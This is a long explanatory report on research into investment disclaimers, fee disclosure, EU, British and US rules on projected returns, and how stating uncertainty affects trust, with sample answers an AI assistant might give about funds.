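The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, requires advertisements that show a fund's past returns to carry a disclaimer warning that past returns don't guarantee future ones and that investors could lose money (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010, *Worthless Warnings?*). The SEC doesn't insist on particular words, but its own version is "Past performance does not guarantee future results" (Newall and Parker, *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*). Funds must also disclose what their fees will cost over the long run, but they do so in a technical prospectus that many investors probably ignore.

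The warning is accurate, since funds that beat similar funds rarely keep doing so, and luck explains most strong records. Fees are a better guide because they recur every year and come out of the return. *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) cites average annual fees of 0.76% for actively managed funds, whose managers pick the investments, and 0.08% for funds that track a market index.

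Companies still advertise past returns heavily. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen) cites a count covering nine years of *Money* magazine, in which 62% of advertisements for share funds mentioned past returns. The advertisements seem to work. *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs* (Taha, 2019) reports that funds in performance advertisements attracted 20% more new money than similar funds that didn't advertise.

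### Advertisements with and without the warning

Mercer and colleagues tested the disclaimer on more than 500 business, law and undergraduate students at two universities, according to Dow Jones' *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010). The researchers called the SEC's disclaimer "completely ineffective". It didn't reduce the students' willingness to invest in the advertised fund or the returns they expected.

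Students may not behave like people with savings to invest. But the setting probably gave the warning a better chance of working, because students in an experiment are likely to read an advertisement more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

Johnson and colleagues ran seven experiments, mostly with people recruited online. In the first, 167 people imagined investing a $1,000 tax refund and compared advertisements for two invented funds. The funds had the same average return, but one had risen steadily and the other had no pattern. The advertisements showed 4, 7 or 11 quarters of returns, with or without the SEC's warning.

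Participants liked the rising fund more when they saw more quarters of results. On a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no preference, the average rose from 5.60 with 4 quarters to 7.04 with 11. The warning made no detectable difference, although 81% of those who saw it recognised it afterwards. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Some participants may also have chosen the rising fund because it looked less risky, so the researchers showed a single fund in their next experiment.

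That experiment, with 120 people, also tested whether a more prominent warning would work better. Moving it from the bottom of the advertisement to the top didn't make people less likely to buy. They were less likely to recognise the SEC's sentence when it was at the top (48%) than when it was at the bottom (71%). Adding a second sentence from the SEC, "Future performance may be lower or higher than the performance data quoted", had no significant effect either.

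### How readers interpret "does not guarantee"

Most people already agree with the warning. In the first experiment by Johnson and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with the SEC's sentence at an average of 7.53 out of 9, whether or not their advertisement had included it. They also tended to agree, with an average of 5.66, that past performance is "highly relevant" to future performance. The two beliefs are compatible, just as a weather forecast can be useful for planning a picnic without guaranteeing sunshine.

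In the second experiment, the researchers asked what the SEC's warning meant. They then asked the same about a stronger version, which cited scientific research as showing that "mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck" and concluded that past performance is irrelevant. The table shows average agreement with four interpretations on a nine-point scale.

| Interpretation | SEC's warning | Stronger warning |
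|---|---|---|
| Past performance is a helpful but uncertain guide | 7.20 | 6.11 |
| The company isn't legally bound to repeat its returns | 6.53 | 6.69 |
| Past performance is completely irrelevant | 5.27 | 6.93 |
| Fund performance is random | 4.74 | 6.58 |

Readers understood the SEC's warning but wrongly concluded from "no guarantee" that a good record is useful evidence, though not proof. Everyone answered about the stronger version of the warning second, which may have exaggerated the difference between responses to the two versions. Even with the stronger version, average agreement that past performance is helpful stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

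Taha, who also worked on the Mercer study, argues that the advertisement itself encourages this reading. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation normally assume a remark is relevant. If a hungry customer asks about restaurants and a shopkeeper mentions one ten minutes away, the customer will assume it's open. Similarly, readers assume a company wouldn't pay to advertise a fund's past returns unless they mattered. A small disclaimer then has to undo an impression that the rest of the advertisement created.

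The argument applies only partly to AI assistants. Someone who asks what a fund earned last year has a reason for wanting the figure, and the assistant can answer without implying anything about next year. But if the user asks which fund to choose and the assistant starts with five-year returns, the user may reasonably infer that those returns should determine the choice.

### Wording that denies the link

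A warning can state directly that good performance tends not to last. Mercer and colleagues tried one that told readers not to expect the advertised returns to continue, because funds that had beaten similar funds "generally do not outperform in the future" and strong performance is "often a matter of chance". They concluded that such a disclaimer would be much more effective than the SEC's, although Dow Jones reported that it still didn't fully dissuade the students.

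Johnson and colleagues found a similar advantage for their own stronger warning. In the second experiment, people rated their likelihood of buying at an average of 6.59 out of 9 with the SEC's warning and 5.68 with the stronger one. They repeated the comparison with 86 university staff members, about three-quarters of whom had invested in mutual funds or something similar, and the averages were 5.23 and 4.29. In both experiments the difference was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

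The lower likelihood of buying could mean that people had stopped chasing past returns, or only that the stronger warning had put them off mutual funds. The university staff were no keener on a fund with eight quarters of good returns than on one with four, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

Another experiment tested this more directly. Seventy people rated their preference between a fund with an eight-quarter run and one with a four-quarter run on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. Those who saw the SEC's warning preferred the longer run (4.89), while those who saw the stronger warning were close to indifferent (4.23). But when participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between the funds, they put an average of $604 into the fund with the longer run after the SEC's warning and $541 after the stronger one, a difference that could be due to chance.

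The stronger warning also overstates the evidence. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite research that found lasting differences between funds because of their costs, their managers' incentives and how they spread their investments. "Cannot perform any better than luck" is too absolute, while Mercer's "generally do not outperform" is closer to the evidence. An assistant shouldn't make a false statement to discourage a bad decision. The stronger warning may also fail to persuade. When the researchers asked the university staff how far they would believe an adviser who called past performance irrelevant, the average answer was 53 out of 100.

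### Sixty choices between two funds

Real investors can see how their funds perform and change their minds. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues let participants do the same in three preregistered experiments with 1,600 Americans recruited online. Each participant chose between a cheap fund and an expensive one 60 times. Each choice represented one month, and participants saw both funds' returns afterwards. People in two of the experiments had previously invested in company shares, and those in the third had not.

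The researchers calculated each fund's monthly return as

return = market index return + random amount − monthly fee

The index returns were actual US stock market returns from December 2013 to November 2018. The random amounts averaged zero for both funds, so only the fees gave either fund an advantage. The annual fees were 0.1% and 0.7% for index funds, and 0.5% and 1.5% for active funds.

Participants could hardly have discovered the cheap fund's advantage by watching the returns. With the settings for index funds, it would beat the expensive fund in only about 51% of months, and after all 60 months it would be ahead for only about 55% of participants. The researchers deliberately made the index funds noisier than most real ones, but short-term luck can easily hide a small difference in fees in real markets too.

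Some participants saw no disclaimer, and others saw the SEC's. In two of the experiments, a third group saw a message saying that some people invest based on past performance, "but funds with low fees have ...". Participants who saw a message had to click a button to acknowledge it, and it then stayed on the screen. The table shows the estimated share of choices that went to the cheap fund after the first round.

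| Participants and funds | No disclaimer | SEC's warning | Low-fee message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had invested in shares; active funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Had not invested in shares; index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

In the remaining experiment, where people who had invested in shares chose between index funds, the SEC's warning again made no significant difference. The low-fee message raised the proportion by about 12 percentage points among people with experience of shares and 23 points among those without.

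These shares don't measure whether people followed the SEC's warning. Someone who ignores past returns and picks a fund at random has followed it, but will choose the cheap fund only half the time. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly people reacted to past returns. In the first round, when participants saw a 12-month record much like one in an advertisement, the warning weakened that reaction in all three experiments. In later rounds, it weakened the reaction for index funds but strengthened it for active funds, perhaps because people credited good months to a skilled manager.

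The SEC's warning can make people rely less on past returns, at least at first, so "completely ineffective" is too harsh. But it doesn't give them anything else to decide by. Nearly half of the participants behaved most like someone following a simple rule of staying with a fund that has just won and considering a switch if it has just lost.

The warning may have harmed some people. Among experienced investors choosing index funds, those with low scores on a financial literacy test picked the expensive fund more often when they saw the SEC's warning. The researchers suggest that people who disregard past returns may treat a high price as a sign of quality. This pattern was statistically clear in only one of the three experiments, so the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that the warning didn't help overall.

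The stakes were small. Participants earned $2.50 plus an average bonus of $4.30, and always choosing the cheap fund would typically have added only 30 to 50 cents. Switching was also free and every round required a choice, whereas many real investors leave their money alone for years. But larger rewards don't necessarily lead people to choose cheaper funds. In an earlier experiment that Newall and Parker describe, Harvard staff could earn up to $94 more by choosing well. They still chose funds that would charge them an average of $456 in fees, when the lowest possible was $310.

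### Directing people to the fees

The low-fee message seems less effective when people have more funds to choose from and the expensive one has the best record. Newall and Parker had earlier tested the message on 1,003 people, who each chose once among four funds with similar strategies.

| Fund | Annual fee | Past return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 8% a year |
| B | 1.5% | 6% a year |
| C | 1.0% | 4% a year |
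| D | 0.5% | 2% a year |

Of the people who saw the SEC's sentence, 12.3% chose the cheapest fund, compared with 20.7% of those who saw the low-fee message. Even with that message, about four in five people chose a more expensive fund. The low-fee message may have worked partly by telling participants how to earn their bonus, so the researchers repeated the test with no bonus. The results were similar, at 13.2% and 21.0%.

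Taken literally, the message is also too strong, because an expensive fund can do better than a cheap one for years. In a third test, with 754 people, the researchers made it more accurate by adding the words "on average". It still worked in that test, where 17.9% of people who saw it chose the cheapest fund, compared with 7.6% of those who saw the SEC's sentence.

Showing the fees in dollars helped too. Fund A's 2% annual fee sounds small but comes to about $435 over ten years on a $1,000 investment. In another experiment, Newall and Parker raised Fund A's past return to 16% to make it more tempting. When experienced investors saw fees as percentages, 67.9% chose Fund A, but only 38.5% chose it when they saw the ten-year cost in dollars. The share choosing the cheapest fund rose from 3.6% to 11.3%. Everyone in this experiment saw the SEC's sentence, so the improvement came from showing the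 fees in dollars.

Pointing people to a better choice doesn't always work. In an experiment with 200 people, Johnson and colleagues tried a message that index funds do better than managed funds over the long term. People responded to it much as they did to the SEC's sentence. This may be because they saw an advertisement for a single fund, with no index fund beside it. Weiss-Cohen's participants, by contrast, could see both fees and act on the message at once.

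### A fixed sentence at the end of every answer

An assistant that ends every financial answer with "figures may change" uses a disclaimer much like the SEC's. None of these experiments involved AI assistants, and they tested warnings about investment returns, not air fares or mortgage rates. But they give reasons to doubt that such a sentence would have much effect. Most of Johnson's participants noticed the SEC's warning and agreed with it, and Weiss-Cohen's participants had to acknowledge it before they could start. Making a vague sentence larger, or asking the user to click on it, may therefore add little.

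The right replacement depends on how the user might misuse the figure. Someone looking at an air fare may only need to know that the airline hasn't agreed to hold it. Someone choosing a fund needs to know that last year's return says little about next year's, and what to compare instead. Suppose that a user asks which of two funds tracking the same index to buy. An assistant might answer:

> Fund A returned 11% last year and Fund B returned 10%. Past performance does not guarantee future results.

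Both sentences are true, but many readers would choose Fund A. A more useful answer would be:

> Both funds track the same index, so last year's difference in returns is a poor guide to next year's. Fund A charges 0.7% a year and Fund B charges 0.1%, a difference of about $60 a year on $10,000. If they are otherwise similar, the cheaper fund is likely to do better on average.

The second answer leaves out last year's returns altogether. Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, urge the SEC to consider going further and reinstating its ban on performance advertisements. If a good disclosure gets people to disregard the data, Taha asked in the Dow Jones report, "Why should it be permitted in the first place?" The fund industry's trade group replied that mutual funds were already the most regulated and transparent products available. A ban would keep accurate information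 from people who want it for other reasons, such as checking how closely an index fund has tracked its index. An assistant can avoid that problem by giving past returns when asked but not volunteering them as a reason to buy.

Specific advice has to be right for the case, however, so it is harder to automate than a disclaimer. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues caution that their low-fee message was true because both funds held the same assets. It could mislead someone comparing a cheap bond fund with a more expensive share fund, where the difference in risk may matter far more than the fee. An assistant that replaced "past performance does not guarantee future results" with "choose the lowest fee" in every answer would still be using a fixed sentence, which could do more damage than the disclaimer when it was wrong.

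## Projected investment returns in European, British and American disclosure rules

People who look up a fund's past returns usually want to know its future returns, which sellers can only estimate. Regulators disagree about whether ordinary investors should see these estimates. The European Union requires sellers to show them, while Britain has replaced them with past performance. The United States generally forbids brokers to publish them, but the ban will loosen in February 2027.

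| Seller | Projected returns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU sellers of packaged products | Required, as four scenarios | Current method in force since January 2023 |
| British sellers of similar products | Not required; a graph shows past performance | In transition until 8 June 2027 |
| US brokers | Banned, with three exceptions | A fourth exception takes effect on 1 February 2027 |
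| US investment advisers | Allowed for a suitable audience | In force |

A projected return holds only if markets behave as its author assumed. Few readers can judge that assumption, and years pass before anyone can compare the projection with the actual return.

### Four scenarios for one investment

In the EU, retail buyers of a packaged retail or insurance-based investment product (PRIIP), such as a fund or an insurance policy with an investment element, must receive a short key information document. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (European Commission, 2017) specifies its contents. One table shows what an example investment, usually €10,000, might be worth at several dates up to the end of the recommended holding period.

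Better Regulation's *Number of scenarios*, which reproduces the rule, lists a favourable, a moderate, an unfavourable and a stress scenario. The stress scenario covers severe effects that the unfavourable one leaves out. Better Regulation's *Part 1 General presentation specifications* requires a standard explanation prominently above the scenario table and, for most products, the minimum return inside the table. The scenarios are shown without probabilities. A reader who wants a single number will probably take the moderate one as the expected result.

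### Why rising markets made the early scenarios too optimistic

When the documents became compulsory in 2018, firms calculated the scenarios for most funds from the previous five years of returns. They worked out the average return and how widely returns had varied, then projected both over the holding period. The moderate scenario was the middle of the resulting range of outcomes. Leaving out some adjustments for volatility, it came to roughly

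moderate value = amount invested × (1 + average annual return over the past five years)^years held

Suppose a fund has no costs and a recommended holding period of five years. It loses 2% a year for five years, then gains 10% a year for the next five. For a €10,000 investment, a document written after the first five years would have given a moderate scenario of about €9,039, and one written after the next five would have given about €16,105, although the fund and its strategy had not changed.

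The other scenarios moved with the average. Firms set the unfavourable scenario at a level that nine in ten of the calculated outcomes exceeded. If the fund's annual returns typically varied by about 10 percentage points, its unfavourable scenario after the good years would have shown a gain of more than €1,000. An investor could reasonably have concluded that losing money was very unlikely.

According to Investment Week's *PRIIPs*, both the firms that make investment products and the consumers who buy them complained that the projected returns were often too optimistic, because the previous five years had been good. The error affected most funds at once, so comparing documents wouldn't have revealed it. It was largest after a long rise in prices, when many people are keen to invest.

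### The method in force since 2023

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2268* (European Commission, 2021) changed how firms calculate projected returns for most funds, and firms have had to use the new method since January 2023. A firm now takes at least ten years of data, filling any gap with a suitable benchmark. It calculates what an investor would have earned over every period of the recommended holding length, starting a new period each month. The worst result becomes the unfavourable scenario, the median the moderate one and the best the favourable one. Firms calculate the stress scenario separately.

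In the example, ten years of data contain 61 overlapping five-year periods. In the median period, which includes two and a half bad years and two and a half good ones, €10,000 grows to about €12,066.

| Method and data | Moderate scenario |
|---|---|
| Original method, after five bad years | €9,039 |
| Original method, after five good years | €16,105 |
| Revised method, all ten years | €12,066 |

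The revised figure would be the same if the good years had come first. The unfavourable scenario would be €9,039, a loss that the original method would not have shown after the good years.

The new method still depends on historical data, though it uses more than the old one. The 61 periods overlap heavily because the data cover just two separate five-year stretches. If both had been good, the worst of the 61 would have been good too, and the unfavourable scenario would again have shown a profit. The next five years could also be worse than any five-year period in the data.

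Long holding periods magnify a small error in the assumed return. Deloitte's *PRIIPs* gives example moderate scenarios in which €10,000 in global shares grows to €14,705 after five years and €217,239 after 40. Both amounts imply growth of about 8% a year. At 6%, the 40-year amount would be about €102,900, less than half as much. Stating the 40-year projection to the nearest euro makes it look far more certain than it is.

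ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, had earlier proposed going further and letting funds publish historical scenarios without forecasting returns. International Adviser reports that the Commission questioned whether this was legal, because the original PRIIPs law requires a forward-looking assessment. The Commission held to this even if historical scenarios "could allegedly better apply to the reality in the market". The revised method is close to a compromise, because its figures for most funds are results investors could have had in the past, but the document still presents them as possible future results.

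EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, marks the 2017 regulation as in force. The Commission proposed wider reforms to retail investment in May 2023, but they have not replaced this way of calculating scenarios.

### Testing the tables on 7,500 people

Before changing the method, the European Commission tested ways of presenting the figures. Its *Consumer testing study* describes an online test of more than 7,500 people in five EU countries. The test covered 11 products and used ten versions of the information on scenarios and past performance. The Commission wanted to know which versions people understood and which helped them compare products and choose between them.

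The format of the scenario table made little difference to people's choices. The EU's financial supervisors, who drafted the revised method, concluded that participants "generally made good investment decisions" whichever table they saw. Better Regulation's *Approach to present performance scenarios* (2020) sets out their view that the existing presentation might not need substantial change, "provided that appropriate figures are shown".

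Whether the scenarios are sound matters more than how the table is laid out. Someone who understands the table and picks the product with the best scenarios has made a good decision only if those scenarios are sound. The original method carried the optimism of the previous five years into its scenarios, so a careful reader would have picked up that optimism more accurately than a careless one. The test also compared one table with another, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better with no projection.

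### Britain's return to past performance

Britain kept the European documents when it left the EU. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British investment markets, removed the scenarios from these documents because it was concerned that they misled investors. It required firms to describe in words what could affect returns instead.

A new system goes further, covering "consumer composite investments", which include funds and other products whose value depends on underlying assets. According to Freshfields' *FCA publishes its final rules for Consumer Composite Investments*, the system combines the disclosure rules for PRIIPs with those for UCITS, the ordinary retail funds. Under the timetable in the FCA's *PS25/20* (2025), the legislation took effect on 6 April 2026 and the whole system will be in force on 8 June 2027.

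The new documents contain a graph of past performance and a score for risk and return. According to the law firm CMS, the graph must show monthly performance, though an earlier draft would have allowed quarterly points. The FCA also lengthened the period used to calculate the score from five years to ten, and firms must simulate the missing years for newer products. The reason is much the same as in the EU, since five calm or profitable years can make a product look safer or more lucrative than it is.

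Firms also have more freedom over the design of their disclosures. Burness Paull, another law firm, says the FCA has removed prescribed templates and expects firms to use and record their own judgement about what helps customers. The new rules rely on the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This freedom lets a firm drop a standard sentence that customers ignore, but it makes documents from different firms harder to compare.

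A graph of past returns is accurate, but it doesn't prevent the mistake the FCA was worried about, because readers can still extend the line. Someone who sees five years of 10% growth and assumes five more will arrive at €16,105, the same amount the EU's original method produced, though in this case no official document has endorsed the figure.

### The American ban and its exceptions

American rules depend on who makes the projection. FINRA Rule 2210(d)(1)(F) bans projections in brokers' communications with the public and forbids brokers to imply that past performance will recur. In the February notice published by the SEC (2026), FINRA says the ban exists because some investors may be unable to understand the limits of projections.

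FINRA (2026) lists three exceptions, which are the only ones in force in December 2026:

- A broker may illustrate a mathematical principle. It can show that $10,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about $26,500 in 20 years, as long as it doesn't present 5% as what a particular investment will earn.
- It may offer an investment analysis tool, meaning interactive software that simulates how likely various outcomes are, if the tool meets the conditions in a separate rule.
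- It may publish a price target for a share or bond in a research report. The target must have a reasonable basis, and the report must disclose the valuation method and the risks.

*The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026) points out that an analyst could write that a share was worth $140, but a broker generally couldn't write that a fund aimed to earn 8% a year.

The SEC approved a fourth exception on 15 October 2026. FINRA first suggested the idea in 2017. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commission suspended it within days, according to Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*. The new exception covers projections, which FINRA treats as estimates drawn from historical data and assumptions, and targeted returns, which it treats as aspirations. The exception takes effect on 1 February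 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*.

To use the exception, a broker will need written procedures designed to ensure that the figure is relevant to the intended audience's likely finances and goals. It will also have to give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where the figure came from.

The SEC's marketing rule, which took effect in 2021, already sets similar conditions for investment advisers. They can advertise "hypothetical performance" if they have procedures to match it to a suitable audience and they explain its assumptions and risks. The term is broader than FINRA's exception. Sidley's *FINRA Proposes to Permit Projected Performance and Targeted Returns in Member Communications* (2026) explains that it also covers results from model portfolios and back-tests, which apply a strategy to old data as if someone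 had been following it at the time. Almazora reports that the SEC fined five advisers in 2024 for advertising hypothetical performance without the required procedures for matching it to an audience.

### Who may see the figure, and what must come with it

FINRA's *Response to Comments* (2026) quotes the SEC's explanation of the audience condition, under which "likely" means an adviser need not know each investor's actual finances and "intended audience" lets the adviser group investors into types. FINRA takes a similar approach. It expects the exception to matter mainly for institutions and other sophisticated investors, and considers projections generally unsuitable for a mass retail audience. But it says that nothing in the amendment specifically limits them to institutions.

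According to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*, the state regulators' association said it couldn't support the change without firmer protection. The association asked FINRA to require procedures ensuring that retail investors who receive projections have the expertise to understand them. It also wanted brokers to show projections to retail investors only when recommending a particular investment or strategy. The final text includes neither condition.

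FINRA instead removed some of the protections in its original proposal, which would have required a broker to have a reasonable basis for its assumptions, disclose whether the return was before or after fees, and explain why real performance might differ. Industry groups called the reasonable-basis condition duplicative, burdensome or unclear. ICI (2026), a letter from the trade group for American investment funds, supported the amended version and noted that the original conditions didn't fully match the SEC's rule for advisers.

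FINRA argues that its general standards already require communications to be fair, balanced and soundly based, and says it hasn't found any situation in which a projection without a reasonable basis could comply with them. This is persuasive for baseless projections but less so for fees, because a broker might think that an investor already knows the target is before costs. If a fund targets 8% a year before fees of 1.5 percentage points, $10,000 would grow over ten years to about $21,600 before fees but only about $18,800 after them. Gayed supports much of the change but would have kept the fee disclosure, and this $2,800 difference is a good reason to keep it.

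Brokers often pass on projections from fund companies. Almazora reports that FINRA expects them to evaluate the source and consider whether the available information supports the figure, but doesn't generally expect them to verify every assumption independently. An AI assistant that finds a target return on a fund company's website is in a similar position. It should at least not turn "the fund aims for 8%" into "the fund is expected to return 8%".

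### Whether investors are better off with a projection

Supporters of projections argue that investors need some idea of the future to plan for it. FindKnowDo's *ICI Backs FINRA Proposal Permitting Projections in Marketing to Retail Investors* summarises the fund industry's case that hypothetical figures, with suitable safeguards, can help people understand volatility and compound returns and work out how to reach a goal such as retirement. Someone deciding how much to save each month has to assume a return, and if the seller doesn't provide one, the saver will probably base it on last year's results.

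The experiments on the past-performance warning support part of this argument, since people still leaned towards funds with longer runs of good returns after reading that past returns guarantee nothing. In the ten-year example, a saver who extrapolated from the latest five years would expect €16,105, and the EU's moderate scenario would lower that to €12,066. But the fund industry profits when people invest, and it argues that projections are useful without comparing savers who saw them with savers who didn't.

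The argument against showing projected returns is that a number shapes people's expectations even when it comes with a warning, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked participants what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. If an obviously random number can move estimates that far, an official-looking projection could have a strong effect, and a warning above the table may not undo it.

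But the wheel experiment tested general knowledge and gave participants a single irrelevant number, whereas a scenario table gives readers several relevant ones. The unfavourable figure may pull expectations down while the favourable one pulls them up, and the experiment doesn't show where a reader's expectations would settle. Anchoring is also a stronger argument against bad projections than against all projections, because a saver anchored on a reasonable figure may plan better than one who extrapolates from a few exceptional years.

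The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the seller's figure is better than the reader's own guess. The EU's original method failed that test after good years, because it projected those returns forward, as a naive investor would, and gave the result official backing. The revised method should do better when the past ten years include both good and bad markets. An American target return could fail more easily, since the seller chooses the number.

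### Answering a question about future returns

A chatbot open to the public has something close to the mass retail audience for which FINRA considers projections unsuitable. But it can ask what the money is for and when the user will need it, which a printed advertisement can't. It can also say where a projection came from. Suppose that a user asks what €10,000 in the example fund might be worth in five years. An assistant might answer:

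> The fund's March 2026 key information document gives a middle figure of €12,066. That is the median result of the five-year periods in the previous ten years, so it isn't a forecast. The worst of those periods would have left you with €9,039 and the best with €16,105. Your result over the next five years could fall outside that range. Will you need this money on a particular date?

The answer gives the loss as well as the gain and states which years the figures are based on. A user who wants only one number can still take €12,066 and ignore the rest, but the question at the end gives the assistant a chance to catch that mistake where it would do the most harm. If the user needs €12,000 for a house deposit in exactly five years, the relevant figure is €9,039, and the assistant should explain that the fund could leave them at least €2,961 short.

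## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust: official statistics and AI answers

An assistant that gives a range, as in the answer about the example fund, admits that it can't be sure of the outcome. Statistical agencies must also decide whether to admit uncertainty when they publish an early estimate. Scientists, journalists and officials have often worried that doing so makes people trust the figure, or the organisation behind it, less. Researchers have tested this on people reading the news and, more recently, on people using AI. How much trust is lost depends a good deal on whether the uncertainty is expressed in numbers or in words.

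### Ranges and verbal statements in news reports

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in all, on how admitting uncertainty affects trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

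The researchers asked separately about trust in the number and trust in the people who wrote the report. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range could be due to chance. Trust in the writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 in the same three conditions.

A reader may doubt an unemployment figure and still trust the statisticians who published it. A similar response would often be a good result for an assistant, because a user who trusts a quoted air fare a little less, but trusts the assistant as much as before, will probably recheck the fare and keep using the assistant.

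The table shows the pooled effects from the four online experiments, relative to giving the number alone. They are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Effect on | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

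The verbal statement reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as the range did. The researchers suggest that a range looks precise, so readers are less likely to take the admission as a sign of incompetence. Readers of the verbal statement also had to guess how large the error might be, and some may have imagined a larger one than the range showed.

A range does less to tell people how large the uncertainty is. In the second experiment, with 877 people, the researchers halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others. Neither change significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed. Few people know whether an error of 71,000 is large for an unemployment figure, and the text included nothing to compare it with. An assistant can add a comparison. For the $300,000 mortgage, "half a percentage point, or about $99 a month" is more useful than the half point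 alone.

The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall of 116,000 in unemployment. Adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" didn't significantly reduce trust in the number. Adding "(±99,000)" reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation, although it gives the same range. The difference may not be reliable, because neither format significantly reduced trust in the fourth experiment, which used migration figures and a representative sample of 1,050 British adults.

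The word "estimated" had no detectable effect. People who read that unemployment fell "by an estimated 116,000" thought the number just as certain as people who read the bare figure. In the interviews about US money transfer forms, all 29 people did understand that "estimated" amounts might change, but the interviewers had asked about the label directly. People who come across the word in a sentence may pass over it, so "an estimated $420" is probably a weak way for an assistant to warn someone that a fare may change.

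The last experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a real article, in which unemployment rose "to 3.9%", "to an estimated 3.9%" or "to an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". In the 1,531 responses the researchers analysed, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to click a survey link and already trusted the statisticians, at an average of 5.28 out of 7, so people who distrust official figures might react differently.

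Admitting uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments, so they don't support the argument that openness wins people over, although giving a range loses little trust. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier American research on environmental risks, in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

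### A pandemic statistic in twelve countries

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower.

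The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the verbal statement by 0.26. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. These effects were all smaller than most in the British experiments, even though the subject was frightening and the top of the range was twice the estimate. They also varied little between countries, except that the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

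A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared a current estimate with a forecast. Some people read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, and others that about 591 a day were likely to die in the coming week. The ranges were 439 to 698 for the past week and 371 to 1,081 for the coming one. Neither range significantly reduced trust in the number or its source. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number by a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not reduce trust in the source.

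This is encouraging for anyone who has to give a range for the future, but the ranges in this study didn't make the numbers seem more uncertain either. People who saw the range for the past week rated the uncertainty at 3.70 out of 7, compared with 3.72 for those who saw no range. Some people who saw the range may have kept their trust because it made no impression on them. A user who ignores a range of fares also keeps trusting the assistant, but gets no useful warning.

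Not all studies have found the same thing. Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic study, in which people expressed less trust in scientists when a forecast of deaths came as a range instead of a single number.

### Growth figures that statisticians expect to revise

Participants in these experiments were never told that a figure was provisional. In *Communicating data uncertainty*, Galvão, Mitchell and Runge warned readers not to take at face value the Office for National Statistics' provisional estimate that Britain's economy had grown by 0.3% in the third quarter of 2019.

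The three economists had already tested how people interpret such figures in *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (2019), which combined a randomised experiment on the public with a survey of experts. In a paper with the same title, Galvão and Mitchell (2022) extended the work to two rounds of an online experiment. A control group saw only the growth estimate, while other groups also saw its uncertainty described in words or numbers.

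Most people understood that growth figures are uncertain, even without help. Those who were shown the uncertainty in numbers had a more realistic idea of its size and trusted the statistical office no less. This result is better than that of the unemployment experiments, where the width of the range made little difference. It also suggests that whether people expect roughly the right amount of change is a better measure of success than trust alone.

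Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment on British growth figures in which adding the sentence "this estimate is likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" had no effect on trust in the source. This is almost exactly the notice an assistant would need. Unlike "could be somewhat higher or lower", it gives a reason for the change, and the reason has nothing to do with carelessness. That may be why it did not reduce trust, although the two sentences come from different experiments and nobody compared them directly.

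Publishers can also show how large the revisions might be. Significance's *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics* describes a Bank of England chart that puts a band of possible values around past as well as future growth. The band shows that the Bank expects large revisions to the figures for some past years.

### The payroll revisions of August 2025

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump accused the agency of rigging its figures, without giving evidence, and fired its head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

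| Month | Previous estimate of jobs added | Revised estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 144,000 | 19,000 | −125,000 |
| June 2025 | 147,000 | 14,000 | −133,000 |

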